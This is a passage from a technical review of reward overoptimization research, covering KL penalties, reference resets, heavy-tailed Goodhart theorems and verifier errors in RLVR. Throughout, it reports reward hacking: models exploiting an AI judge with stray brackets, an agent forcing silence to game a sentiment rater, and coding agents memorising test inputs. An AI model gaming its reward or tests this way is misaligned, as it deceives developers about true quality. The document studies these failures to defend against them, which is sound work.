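Most later work starts from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Human ratings were too expensive to collect at every stage of training, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with six billion parameters in place of human raters and treated its scores as the truth. They used the gold model to compare 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the results. Finally, they optimised a language model against a proxy and scored its answers with both the proxy and the gold model.

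The gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. The gold score closely followed d(a − b ln d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model and a and b are constants fitted to the data. This curve peaks where ln d = a/b − 1. Larger proxy models had a smaller b, so training could move the language model further from the starting model before its answers got worse.

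Most of these runs had no KL penalty. In one set of runs, Gao and colleagues varied its weight and found that the gold score depended only on how far the model had moved from the trusted model. A heavier penalty made the model settle at an earlier point on the same curve, much as stopping training early would. The penalty raised the proxy score at a given distance but not the gold score, so the gap between them widened.

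A penalty that acts like early stopping still has some value. If β happens to make the model settle near the peak of true quality, the model stays near it through further training, whereas a model without the penalty would move past it. But finding the right β requires a measure of true quality, and a designer with such a measure could save the model at its peak and skip the penalty.

Gao and colleagues warn that the result may be particularly sensitive to training settings. Their training method already discouraged updates that moved the policy far from a recent version, and this seemed to cause less over-optimisation than the explicit penalty did, though they could not explain why. They also caution against using divergence as a general measure of optimisation, because picking the best of several answers improved the gold score with far less divergence than reinforcement learning needed.

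### Why some developers dropped it

By 2025, some developers had removed the penalty from training on tasks with checkable answers. *GLM-4.5* (2025), the technical report on a Chinese open-weight model, states that the model's reasoning training used GRPO, the group-comparison method described earlier, without the KL penalty. *Olmo 3* (2025), on a fully open American model, calls the removal common practice and reports that it allowed freer updates without causing over-optimisation or instability. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that different domains benefit from different penalty strengths, and that in mathematics a weak penalty or none can work better.

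The formula suggests why. A KL penalty holds back rare correct answers as well as rare exploits. Suppose the reference model solves a hard problem once in a million attempts, and a correct solution earns one point. At β = 0.1, the best policy solves it only about 2% of the time. A designer using a reward model might accept that loss, because an unusual answer with a high score may well be an exploit. But an unusual answer that passes a good verifier is more likely to be right, although verifiers also have faults.

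Developers may also drop the penalty because the reference model takes up memory. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) describes a science and mathematics model whose developers did so because the policy and the reference model would not both fit in the memory of their two processors. The penalty still takes fewer resources than collecting new human ratings.

Removing the penalty can do harm even when the reward is sound. *ReToolSQL* (2026) trained a model to turn questions into database queries. Without the penalty, the entropy of its outputs, a measure of their variety, fell from about 0.40 to 0.10 within 40 steps, and accuracy then stopped improving. A small penalty early in training slowed this fall, and accuracy kept rising for longer. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO without a penalty collapsed on tasks that gave a rare reward only at the end, and its errors increased during training. The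 penalty in this second paper measured the distance from the policy that had produced the latest batch of answers, so it limited how fast the model changed but did not tie it to a fixed starting point.

### Where the penalty earns its place

In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) tested the same penalty with one reward that was hard to exploit and one that was easy. They trained two small models on school mathematics problems. In some runs, a rule checked the final answer and its format. In others, a small language model acted as a judge, which saw the correct answer and rated the response from 1 to 5. They also tried an alternative to the penalty called gradient regularisation. The table shows the share of test problems each model solved.

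| Training method | Rule, 0.5 billion parameters | Rule, 1.5 billion | AI judge, 0.5 billion | AI judge, 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No restraint | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularisation | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

With the rule, the KL penalty lowered the smaller model's score by eight points and made almost no difference to the larger model's. Without any restraint, models learned to exploit the judge with extra brackets and invented formatting tags. When trained with the judge, the larger model ended up solving 55.5% of the problems with the penalty and 1.9% without any restraint, which was far fewer than before training.

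Gradient regularisation did better still in all four columns. This method subtracts a penalty proportional to the squared length of the gradient, which measures how steeply the expected reward changes as the model's parameters change. The penalty steers training away from narrow peaks, where a slight change to the model would greatly change the score. Ackermann and colleagues argue that such peaks are often errors in the proxy. True quality should vary smoothly between similar answers, so a score that jumps because of a few extra brackets is suspect. Unlike the KL penalty, gradient regularisation does not hold the model near its starting point.

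The proof by Ackermann and colleagues assumes that actions vary smoothly, which is not true of text, and it covers only errors that form sharp peaks. A reward for users' approval, for example, might overrate flattery. A proxy that overrates such a broad class of answers could have a wide, flat peak. The researchers acknowledge that their method could then encourage reward hacking, although they did not see this happen.

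The KL penalty can preserve reward hacking that training would otherwise have reduced. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) trained a model with about 100,000 parameters to multiply single digits. For each of 64 problems, their verifier accepted the right answer and one wrong answer. At the optimum of the penalised objective, the two accepted answers keep the same relative odds as in the reference model, because equal rewards multiply both probabilities by the same factor. About 13% of the starting model's accepted answers were wrong, so the predicted share after training is also about 13%.

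When each wrong answer was accepted on only one problem, training without the penalty did better than the formula predicts. Each wrong answer was rejected on the other 63 problems, and because the model uses the same parameters for every problem, those rejections also made the answer less likely on the one problem where it was accepted. The share of accepted answers that were wrong fell by about ten percentage points. Raising β to 0.3 removed all of this improvement and cut true accuracy from 0.978 to 0.821.

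The opposite happened when the verifier accepted the same wrong answer on every problem. No problem made that answer less likely, and at a higher learning rate its share of the accepted answers rose by about 60 percentage points. A pull towards the starting model should help then. Li and colleagues conclude that the penalty helps only when the reference model's mix of accepted answers is better than the mix that training would reach without it. Their model is far smaller than any chatbot, but the larger model in the judge experiment meets this condition, since it solved 37.5% of the problems before training and 1.9% after training without restraint.

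### Moving the reference model

A fixed reference model becomes a poor standard as the policy improves. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a designer who wants to come within a given distance of the best possible reward must shrink the weight on a fixed penalty in proportion to that distance. A penalty that weak lets the policy take large detours during training. In one example the paper constructs, the starting model gives the best answer at least one time in six, but training makes that answer exponentially rare even as the average reward rises, and recovery takes exponentially many steps.

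Their remedy is the *reference reset*, which periodically replaces the reference model with the current policy. Each round can then use a strong penalty and make a small, safe improvement, and the improvements add up. They prove that if training solves each round accurately enough, the final policy comes close to the best reward. For most prompts, its chance of giving the best answer also never falls below half the starting model's.

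Resetting the reference model to the latest policy after each round allows a high reward under a strong penalty, but the penalty no longer limits how far the policy moves from the original model. If every round reaches its optimum, k rounds at weight β give the same policy as a single round at β/k. In the earlier example at β = 0.1, the exploit has 18% of the two answers' probability after one round. The next round multiplies the exploit's odds by another 22,000, which takes it above 99.9%. Huang and colleagues treat the reward as the goal itself. If the reward is a faulty proxy, the "best answer" in their theorem may be an exploit, and the theorem then guarantees that training will reach it efficiently.

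In practice, resets have sometimes improved true quality. Ackermann and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts and, like Gao and colleagues, measured true quality with a separate gold model. For a model with one billion parameters, resets raised the share of summaries that the gold model rated above a human-written one from 62.2% to 78.1%. Lowering β on a fixed penalty did not match this gain, so the benefit can't come only from the weaker pull that the formula describes. Ackermann and colleagues attribute it to long training within each round, which they say settles the policy on a flatter peak, where the reward model is more accurate.

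However, resets made no real difference to one of the four models in the summary experiment, and on general instructions the largest model did slightly better with a fixed penalty, winning 52.8% of comparisons, compared with 49.2% with resets. Developers also use resets to stabilise training. In *Scaling Up RL* (2025), a longer training run suddenly lost accuracy on programming problems, and in other cases progress stalled while the divergence jumped. Replacing the reference model and clearing the optimiser's memory of past updates restored stability.

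### Penalising only suspicious answers

Another way to avoid holding back good answers is to apply the penalty only where the proxy seems unreliable. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) does this for image generators. It compares each image's rank within its batch under the proxy reward with its average rank under two other reward models. An image that ranks much higher under the proxy is probably exploiting it, so GARDO applies the KL penalty only to the images with the largest gaps, about 10% of the total. It also resets the reference model and gives extra credit to good images that differ from the rest of their group.

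In one test, the proxy measured how accurately an image displayed the requested text. The quality score in the table comes from HPSv3, a model of human preferences that was not used in training.

| Training method | Steps | Text accuracy | Quality | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 0.58 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| No penalty | 600 | 0.92 | 8.32 | 19.37 |
| Penalty on every image | 600 | 0.86 | 9.89 | 21.32 |
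| GARDO | 600 | 0.92 | 9.75 | 21.60 |
| GARDO | 1,400 | 0.96 | 9.51 | 21.03 |

At 600 steps, GARDO matched the text accuracy of training without a penalty and kept image quality at its starting level. Without the extra reward for diversity, the quality score was lower, at 9.22, so the selective penalty was not solely responsible for this result. With 800 more steps, text accuracy rose further while quality and diversity fell slightly, which is the direction Goodhart's law predicts. The experiment does not show where the decline would stop.

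GARDO had a clearer drawback in a second test, where the proxy checked whether images contained the right objects in the right arrangement. After 2,000 steps, GARDO scored 0.95 on the proxy, compared with 0.81 for a uniform penalty, which applies to every image. But its quality score was 9.27, below the original model's 9.70 and the uniform penalty's 10.17. A designer who cared more about general quality than about the arrangement of objects would have preferred the uniform penalty.

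GARDO also depends on its two extra reward models. If they overrate the same images as the proxy does, the ranks agree and those images are not penalised. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) needs no extra models. It strengthens the penalty as an image's reward rises, because late in training loopholes are most likely to appear at the highest scores. But an excellent image then receives the same strong penalty as an exploit with the same score.

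## Proofs of when the distance penalty holds and fails

A proof can cover any amount of optimisation pressure, as long as its assumptions hold. The KL penalty on an exploit grows only with the logarithm of the exploit's rarity, so the penalty may fail if the rewards for rarer exploits grow faster than that. Whether they do depends on how the proxy's errors are distributed.

### Rare but enormous errors

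*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) defines the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is an answer's true value and X is the proxy's error. Its results depend on the tail of a distribution, meaning how quickly the chance of a score above x shrinks as x grows. A tail is *heavy* if this chance shrinks more slowly than every exponential e^(−kx) with k above zero, and *light* otherwise. Human heights have a light tail, while financial returns have a heavy one.

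Kwa and colleagues prove that if the reference model's rewards have a heavy tail, some policy can achieve an arbitrarily high average reward while its KL divergence from the reference model stays arbitrarily close to zero. This policy copies the reference model almost all the time, but a small share of its answers, say 10/t, score above a huge threshold t. Those answers contribute at least ten points to the average, because 10/t × t = 10.

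Suppose the reference model scores above x with probability 1/x³, which is a heavy tail. With a threshold t of 1,000, the policy scores above t once in 100 answers, compared with once in a billion for the reference model, and the divergence is about 0.15. With t = 1,000,000, the policy does so once in 100,000 answers and the divergence is about 0.0003. The average reward rises by at least ten points in both cases, so at the higher threshold this gain requires almost no divergence. If the probability is e^(−x) instead, which is a light tail, the same method produces a divergence of about 10 at both thresholds.

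If the true value V has a light tail, a policy with almost no divergence from the reference model has almost the same average V as that model. The proxy reward can therefore rise without limit while the answers are no better than before training. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart.

The proof shows that such policies exist, but training might not find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and divergence would both keep growing, which could let true value grow too. They are more worried about training that caps the divergence. A policy that has reached the cap can still raise its reward by making its exploits more extreme. It can offset the added divergence by letting the quality of its other answers slip.

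### When errors are light-tailed

The penalty works much better if value and error both have light tails and are independent, so that knowing an answer's value doesn't help predict its error. The best policy multiplies each answer's probability by exp(U/β), which equals exp(V/β) × exp(X/β). Training therefore favours valuable answers as strongly as it would with a perfect proxy, but it also favours overrated ones. If V and X follow bell curves with variances of 1 and 4, average value rises by 1/β and average error by 4/β. Only a fifth of the measured gain is true value, but average true value keeps rising as the penalty weight β falls. Kwa and colleagues prove that this average rises without limit if V has no upper bound.

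Independence is a strong assumption, but it isn't enough to require only that the error average zero at every level of quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which a light-tailed error meets this weaker condition, but only answers of middling quality have any error. The highest scores then go almost entirely to middling answers. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested appeared to have light tails, yet Gao and colleagues saw true quality fall. Kwa and colleagues suspect that a dependence between error and value explains this.

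El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also prove that the damage depends on the tail of the error, meaning the gap between goal and measure. They separate a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption that goal and error are independent and shows that a heavier tail is not always more dangerous. When the goal is light-tailed and the error is heavy-tailed, the goal's expected value can fall to zero, and it falls faster when the error's tail is somewhat thinner.

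### What the reward models looked like

To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, with 7 billion. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chatbot. The results were consistent with light tails, although Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. The chatbot's texts matter more because they are closer to what a real reference model would produce.

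Random samples seldom reach the extreme tail, so the researchers also searched for token sequences with high scores. The best one scored about 2.6 points above the chatbot's average, but the chatbot would produce it with a probability of about e^(−1340). A policy that used it in 1% of its answers would gain about 0.026 points and have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats (the unit when the logarithms are natural). That gain is very small for such a large divergence, which is some evidence that the penalty holds.

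The search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, and a stronger search might do better. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to find nonsense that leading reward models rated above good answers. They applied no KL penalty, so their result does not show how large a penalty such text would receive.

A ceiling on the reward, like the one Armstrong and Levinstein proposed, rules out heavy tails. But it can distort a goal whose real stakes are heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would ignore huge gains and losses if its designers clipped its rewards.

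### A reference model that only imitates

Even with a well-behaved reward, the reference model may not be trustworthy. It is usually a language model trained to predict what people write, so it only approximates the people developers trust. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows how much can go wrong because of this approximation.

Suppose a trusted person never takes some harmful action, but an imitator of that person gives it a probability of 1%. The imitator is excellent by the usual standard, because the person's divergence from it is only about 0.01. A policy that takes the harmful action 1% of the time has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the person. Training the imitator to predict well keeps the person's divergence from the imitator small, but it doesn't limit the policy's divergence from the person.

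The main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every computer program that might describe the person's behaviour. The imitator starts by giving each program a weight that halves with every extra bit of length, then shifts weight towards the programs that predict the person well. For any program that has predicted well so far, a slightly longer one behaves identically until some event that has never happened before, and then does whatever earns the most reward. Past observations fit both programs equally well, so the longer one has less weight only because of its extra length.

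If the extra instructions take 30 bits, the longer program has about a billionth of the shorter one's weight. When the new event happens, the imitator therefore assigns at least about a billionth of its probability to reward-maximising behaviour. A policy that switches completely to this behaviour incurs a one-time distance penalty of about 21 nats, the natural logarithm of a billion, however long the behaviour continues.

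In general, when something unprecedented happens, there is a policy with nearly the highest possible reward whose total divergence from the imitator is small. The limit on this divergence depends on the number of bits needed to describe the event, the reward and the target reward level, plus a small constant, but not on how well the trusted person behaved.

More training data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened. Cohen and colleagues compare the simplest thing that happened to you for the first time last month with the simplest thing that first happened in your second month of life. The recent one is probably harder to describe, but not by much. They prove that, as training data grows, the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any unbounded computable function. The divergence a designer can safely allow grows just as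 slowly.

The theorem matters for safety only if nearly maximal reward is harmful and the agent is clever enough to find the harmful strategy. Cohen and colleagues argue that both could be true of an advanced agent that can interfere with its own reward. They do not conclude that KL divergence is the wrong measure, since limiting the total variation distance, another common measure of how far apart two policies are, works worse even with a perfect copy of the trusted person. Under that limit, only the actions that maximise reward become more likely.

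### A teacher that learned to say nothing

No computer can run the ideal imitator, so Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument using Mixtral, an open language model, as the reference model. In a conversation between a teacher and a student, the agent wrote the teacher's lines and Mixtral wrote the student's. An automatic sentiment rater rewarded the agent for positive replies from the student.

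They first tried an ordinary penalty with a fixed weight. Once the agent found a rewarding strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty, and a weight large enough to prevent this stopped the agent from learning at all. They then built an agent with a hard cap on total divergence, either 10 or 20 nats for a whole 256-token conversation.

An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned 0.5, so a string of them earned a substantial reward. With 20 nats, the agent used much of its budget early on to establish a pattern in which neither side said anything. After a few silent turns, Mixtral predicted more silence, so continuing the pattern used almost none of the budget. The agent also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more replies. With 10 nats, the agent used most of its budget trying to force silence but could not always do so.

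GPT-3.5 then compared pairs of transcripts and preferred the original model's teacher to the 10-nat agent in 84.7% of cases and to the 20-nat agent in 88.7%. A budget of 10 nats lets a policy always do something that the reference model does about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would keep saying nothing to a student who had just said "I didn't want to bother you". If they are right, the agent stayed within 10 nats of Mixtral but moved more than 10 nats from the people Mixtral imitates.

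With the same total budget, silence was about as frequent in longer conversations as in shorter ones at 10 nats, and more frequent at 20, although the divergence per token was lower. A developer who watches only the average divergence per token would miss this.

The experiment was small, with three runs at 20 nats and four at 10, one of which the researchers discarded because the agent had learned too little. It also did not test the theorem's step that reward-maximising behaviour is simple to describe because it maximises reward, since silence is simple to describe for a different reason.

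### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the ordinary imitator with a pessimistic one from earlier work by Cohen, Hutter and Nanda. The pessimistic imitator keeps a set of plausible descriptions of the trusted person and gives each action the lowest probability any of them gives it. Suppose the person is frank 90% of the time and flatters 10% under one description, and 80% and 20% under another. The imitator then gives frankness 80% and flattery 10%. The remaining 10% is the probability that it asks a person for help.

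If the true description is in the set, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the person does. Any policy within 10 nats of the imitator is therefore also within 10 nats of the person, and gives zero probability to any action the person would never take. By keeping more descriptions, the designer can make the set as likely as desired to contain the true one, but the imitator then asks for help more often. The earlier work proved that these requests become rare over time.

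This is attractive in theory because it repairs the reference model and leaves the penalty unchanged. But nobody knows how to compute a good approximation for a language model. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of separately trained models might be a step towards one, though they hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible. The method would also hold back any useful behaviour that the trusted people might never show.

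### Penalising unfamiliar situations

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, try to establish how much real improvement a penalty can guarantee. They call a reward a proxy if it correlates with the true reward in the situations the reference policy encounters. They count optimising the proxy as reward hacking only if it leaves the true reward lower than the reference policy's. In their traffic simulation, average speed is a good proxy for short journey times as long as cars drive normally. A policy trained on speed alone made its cars block the on-ramps, so motorway traffic moved freely while the cars behind them waited indefinitely.

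Human drivers almost never block a ramp, so a penalty for unfamiliar situations would discourage a policy from blocking one. The KL penalty used for chatbots instead compares the actions two policies take in a given situation, but small differences can add up in longer tasks. In a simulation of diabetes care, a policy gave slightly less insulin than the reference policy at each step, and the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore compare *occupancy measures*, which record how often each policy reaches each situation and takes each action there.

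They also replace KL with the *chi-squared divergence*, which averages the ratio of the new policy's probability to the reference policy's, without taking a logarithm, and subtracts one. A policy that always gives the earlier one-in-100,000 exploit has a KL divergence of 11.5 and a chi-squared divergence of 99,999. The penalty uses the square root of the chi-squared divergence, which is about 316.

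Let r be the correlation between proxy and true reward under the reference policy, and measure gains in standard deviations under that policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × chi-squared divergence)) / r

The proof splits the proxy into a part that follows the true reward and a remainder. Under the reference policy, the remainder has a variance of 1 − r². Changing the policy can shift the remainder's average by at most its standard deviation under the reference policy times the square root of the chi-squared divergence, so any proxy gain beyond that amount must come from the part that follows the true reward.

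With a correlation of 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 and a divergence of 1, the true gain is at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5. If the same proxy gain requires a divergence of 4, the lower bound falls to −0.25 and no longer guarantees improvement. With a reliable value for the correlation r, a designer can calculate this bound during training and stop before it turns negative. In some environments the bound can never rise above zero, even when a better policy exists. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that penalties that compare only actions cannot give such a guarantee in general.

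### Results by environment

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties in five environments. The chatbot test used a large reward model as the true reward and a small one as the proxy. In the tomato test, the proxy also rewarded a watering robot for standing in a sprinkler, where every plant looked watered. The table gives the median true reward over five runs. Higher is better, and each row has its own scale.

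| Environment | Reference policy | No penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on actions | Chi-squared on situations and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.17 |
| Blood glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | same as actions |
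| Tomato watering | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 9.17 |

Every penalty prevented the collapse that occurred without one. Comparing situations helped most clearly in the glucose test, where penalties on actions did no better than the reference policy. Training directly on the true reward reached −43.4 there, so the proxy with the new penalty achieved most of the possible gain. In the pandemic test, training on the true reward reached −2.65, so the proxy with the new penalty achieved little of the possible gain.

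The evidence for chi-squared over KL is weaker. On the chatbot, the difference was 0.13, and in the pandemic test a KL penalty on situations alone did best, at −10.24. The table also overstates how well all of the penalties would work in practice, because the researchers chose each penalty's weight using the true reward, which a designer would not have.

Nobody can calculate an occupancy measure exactly in a large environment, so Laidlaw and colleagues trained a second network, called a discriminator, to tell the two policies' behaviour apart and estimated the divergence from its output. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) report that the discriminator had too little training, so policies still visited situations that the reference policy never reached, where the theorem gives no protection. More training greatly reduced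 these visits.

Liu and colleagues also train the policy against the worst reward that has the assumed correlation, r, with the proxy. This gives a tighter guarantee. In the example with a correlation of 0.8 and a divergence of 1, the guaranteed gain rises from 0.5 to 0.8. Their policies did better than the original method in the worst case. But they still had to assume a value for r, and used values ranging from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose. They acknowledge there is no principled way to choose r.

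### Chi-squared and heavy tails

A chi-squared penalty also blocks the exploits Kwa and colleagues described, which incur almost no KL penalty. In the example with a 1/x³ tail, raising the threshold from 1,000 to 1,000,000 cuts the KL divergence from 0.15 to 0.0003 but raises the chi-squared divergence from about 100,000 to about 100 million.

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version for Rényi divergences, a family that includes KL at order 1 and a form of chi-squared at order 2. Above order 1, a fixed limit on the divergence also limits how far the average proxy reward can be inflated, for tails such as e^(−√x) that are heavy but thinner than 1/x³. The result does not guarantee that the answers improve.

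They tested the idea on a chatbot with 1.5 billion parameters. Since common reward models look light-tailed on ordinary prompts, they made the tail heavy by raising each reward to a power of up to 10 while keeping its sign. Under a KL penalty, the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed. Under penalties of order 2 to 10, it generally rose and levelled off. However, they gave every penalty a weight of 1, and a higher-order divergence is never smaller than KL for the same pair of policies. Some of the advantage may therefore come from the penalty being stronger rather than better shaped.

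### Which assumptions fit current models

Heavy-tailed error seems unlikely for the reward models that researchers have measured, at least on ordinary text. But the reassuring theorem for light-tailed error assumes that errors are independent of quality, and Gao and colleagues' results suggest that they are not. Kwa and colleagues' theory therefore doesn't settle what a KL penalty will do for a typical chatbot. Heavy-tailed error is more plausible where the reward is a real-world outcome, such as trading profit.

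Cohen and colleagues' ideal imitator is far from any real model. They also make a practical claim that a predictive model leaves enough probability on simple, odd behaviour for an optimiser to use. This is much more plausible, and there is some direct evidence for it from Mixtral. The problem should matter most for agents that work for long periods and keep meeting new situations.

Laidlaw and colleagues' assumption of a correlation is modest, because designers usually check a proxy on the reference model's own behaviour. Comparing situations as well as actions could matter a great deal for an agent that browses, runs code and reacts to the results, but it adds nothing for a chatbot that gives one answer and stops.

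But their guarantee weakens quickly as answers get longer. Suppose a policy changes each token's probabilities independently and only slightly, with a chi-squared divergence of 0.01 per token. Chi-squared divergence compounds across tokens, so it reaches about 21,000 for a 1,000-token answer, whereas KL divergence adds up to only about 5. With a correlation of 0.8, the proxy reward would have to rise by about 87 standard deviations before the formula guaranteed any improvement. With a smaller rise, the policy might still be much better than the reference model, but the theorem could not show it.

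## Errors in the reward and what a correction must know

A distance penalty limits how far a proxy's errors can move a policy, but it doesn't correct them. To correct them, a designer has to know what kind of errors they are and which answers they affect.

### Four ways a measure fails

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways a measure can fail once someone optimises it. Each upsets a balance of incentives differently.

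*Regressional* failure comes from ordinary measurement error. The student with the top exam mark is usually both good and lucky, because choosing the highest score selects for both. When a drive and a counterweight both contain errors, the answers with the best combined score tend to have overstated rewards and understated penalties. The balance then restrains less than it appears to. Further optimisation still helps on average if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true merit, as in the theorem by Kwa and colleagues.

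*Extremal* failure occurs when a measure tracks the goal in ordinary cases but not in extreme ones. A penalty of two points per false claim might suit wrong dates but be far too small for a wrong drug dose, which may never have come up in testing. The KL penalty mainly addresses this kind of failure, because it keeps the policy near behaviour the designer has checked.

*Causal* failure occurs when a measure is correlated with the goal but raising the measure does not advance the goal. Wahi reports that when a revised prompt adopted the vocabulary an AI judge favoured, the share of explanations that passed the judge rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision in identifying defects did not change. Good explanations may tend to use those words, but adding them does not improve an explanation. An opposing incentive that targets a symptom has the same weakness. For example, penalising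 visible signs of misconduct can teach a system to conceal it.

*Adversarial* failure requires another agent with its own goals, which learns how the measure works and acts to score well. A designer may have chosen a penalty's weight by observing a system that did not take its grader into account. Those observations are a poor guide to the penalty's effect once the system does so.

### What the proxy leaves out

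A proxy can also measure some things perfectly and leave others out. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model a world with several features that people always want more of. Resources are limited, so beyond some point raising one feature means lowering another. They prove that if an AI system optimises a proxy covering only some of the features, and the process converges, every omitted feature ends at its lowest possible level. As long as an omitted feature is above that level, the system can raise the proxy by taking resources from it.

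Suppose a chatbot can divide up to 12 units of effort between a pleasant tone, accuracy and warnings about risks. The true value of its answers is the sum of the square roots of the three amounts, but the proxy counts only tone and accuracy. The chatbot starts with 2 units on each of the three, for a true value of 4.24. Training first uses the spare effort to raise tone and accuracy to 5 units each, which lifts the true value to 5.89. After that, the proxy can rise only if effort moves away from warnings. The chatbot ends with 6 units on tone, 6 on accuracy and none on warnings, and the true value falls to 4.90. A proxy that counted all three would have led to 4 units on each and a true value of 6.

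Accuracy could be the counterweight in this example. Weighting it more heavily would move effort from tone to accuracy, but the warnings would still get none. Li and Shi's voice assistant, which became worse at chaining look-ups when they trained it to be brief, looks like a real case of this.

If the true value used logarithms instead of square roots, it would fall without limit as the warnings approached zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give exact conditions under which optimising an incomplete proxy makes the outcome arbitrarily bad. This result depends on competition for resources, so leaving out a feature that needs almost no resources to maintain may do little harm. They also show that a designer can do better by using a reward that refers to the whole state of the world or by revising the proxy as optimisation proceeds.

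### How accepted errors grow

A verifier can also check the right thing and still accept wrong answers. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), an answer typically earns a reward of 1 if the verifier accepts it and 0 otherwise. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) study how such mistakes affect training. They divide answers into correct answers, accepted errors and rejected answers. In one task they discuss, a model must infer a general rule from labelled examples. Trained models often list each example's label instead of giving a rule, and the verifier accepts this because it checks only the labels.

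Accepted errors are common in current coding work. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, from a small file parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, while hidden tests combined those features as a real user would. Every leading agent passed nearly all the visible tests. The largest gap between the visible and hidden pass rates was 21 percentage points on tasks under 10,000 lines of code and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines. In place of a compiler, one agent wrote a 2,900-line program that stored the test inputs.

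Zhao and colleagues call this gap reward hacking, though an agent that honestly tries and fails to make the parts work together produces the same gap. A verifier that ran only the visible tests would reward both agents' programs, so the distinction makes no difference to training.

The verifier's reward depends on how many answers it accepts, regardless of how many of those are correct. Suppose it accepts 60% of a model's answers and 30% of those are wrong, so 42% of all answers are both accepted and correct. If training raises acceptance to 70% and the error share among accepted answers to 45%, the reward rises but the 42% falls to 38.5%. If the error share rises only to 35%, the 42% increases to 45.5%. Training therefore becomes harmful when the higher error share loses more correct answers than the higher acceptance rate adds.

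Moya and colleagues trace the growth of the error share to two forces, the first of which they call *hack bias*. Errors earn full reward, so each training step shifts the model towards them in proportion to their share of accepted answers. Hack bias never pushes the error share down, and it tends to strengthen as errors spread.

The second force, called *leakage*, is positive when a change that favours correct answers over rejected ones also favours errors over correct answers. For example, a coding model might learn from its correct programs to print results in the format the tests expect, which could help test-memorising programs even more than correct ones. Leakage can also be negative, in which case learning the task properly suppresses errors.

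For each group of answers, let s be the gradient of the logarithm of its probability, which gives the direction in which changing the model's parameters makes that group more common fastest. With G for correct answers, H for accepted errors, N for rejected answers and q for the error share, the error share grows when

(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q × |s_H − s_G|² > 0

The first term is leakage and the second is hack bias. If |s_H − s_G|² is 1 and leakage is −0.3, errors spread when they make up more than 30% of accepted answers and shrink when they make up less. The same verifier can therefore be safe for one starting model and harmful for another, although the threshold also moves as the model changes.

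In the simplest case, a single question has one correct answer, one accepted error and one rejected answer, each with its own adjustable parameter. The error's share of answers grows whenever the error is more common than the correct answer. Suppose the model starts with 20% correct answers, 30% errors and 50% rejected answers. Correct answers rise to a little under 30% and then decline. When the decline begins, errors are already more than half of all answers. A developer watching the acceptance rate would see it improve throughout.

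Moya and colleagues saw all three possible patterns in simulations of a simple choice problem. When errors initially made up 10% of accepted answers, reward and correctness rose together. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout.

### What the verifier's record leaves open

The paper's main negative result is that no correction based only on the training record can guarantee fewer errors without losing correct answers. This holds even if the record includes every question, answer, verdict and parameter value.

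Suppose a shop's chatbot is trained with a verifier that accepts any answer stating a refund period. The chatbot says 14 days half the time and 30 days the other half. Which half is wrong depends on whether the shop's policy is 14 or 30 days. The verifier accepts both answers, so training runs the same way and leaves the same record under either policy.

Any correction computed from that record must also be the same in both cases, so one that works under one policy must fail under the other. For example, a correction that makes "30 days" rarer removes errors under the first policy and correct answers under the second.

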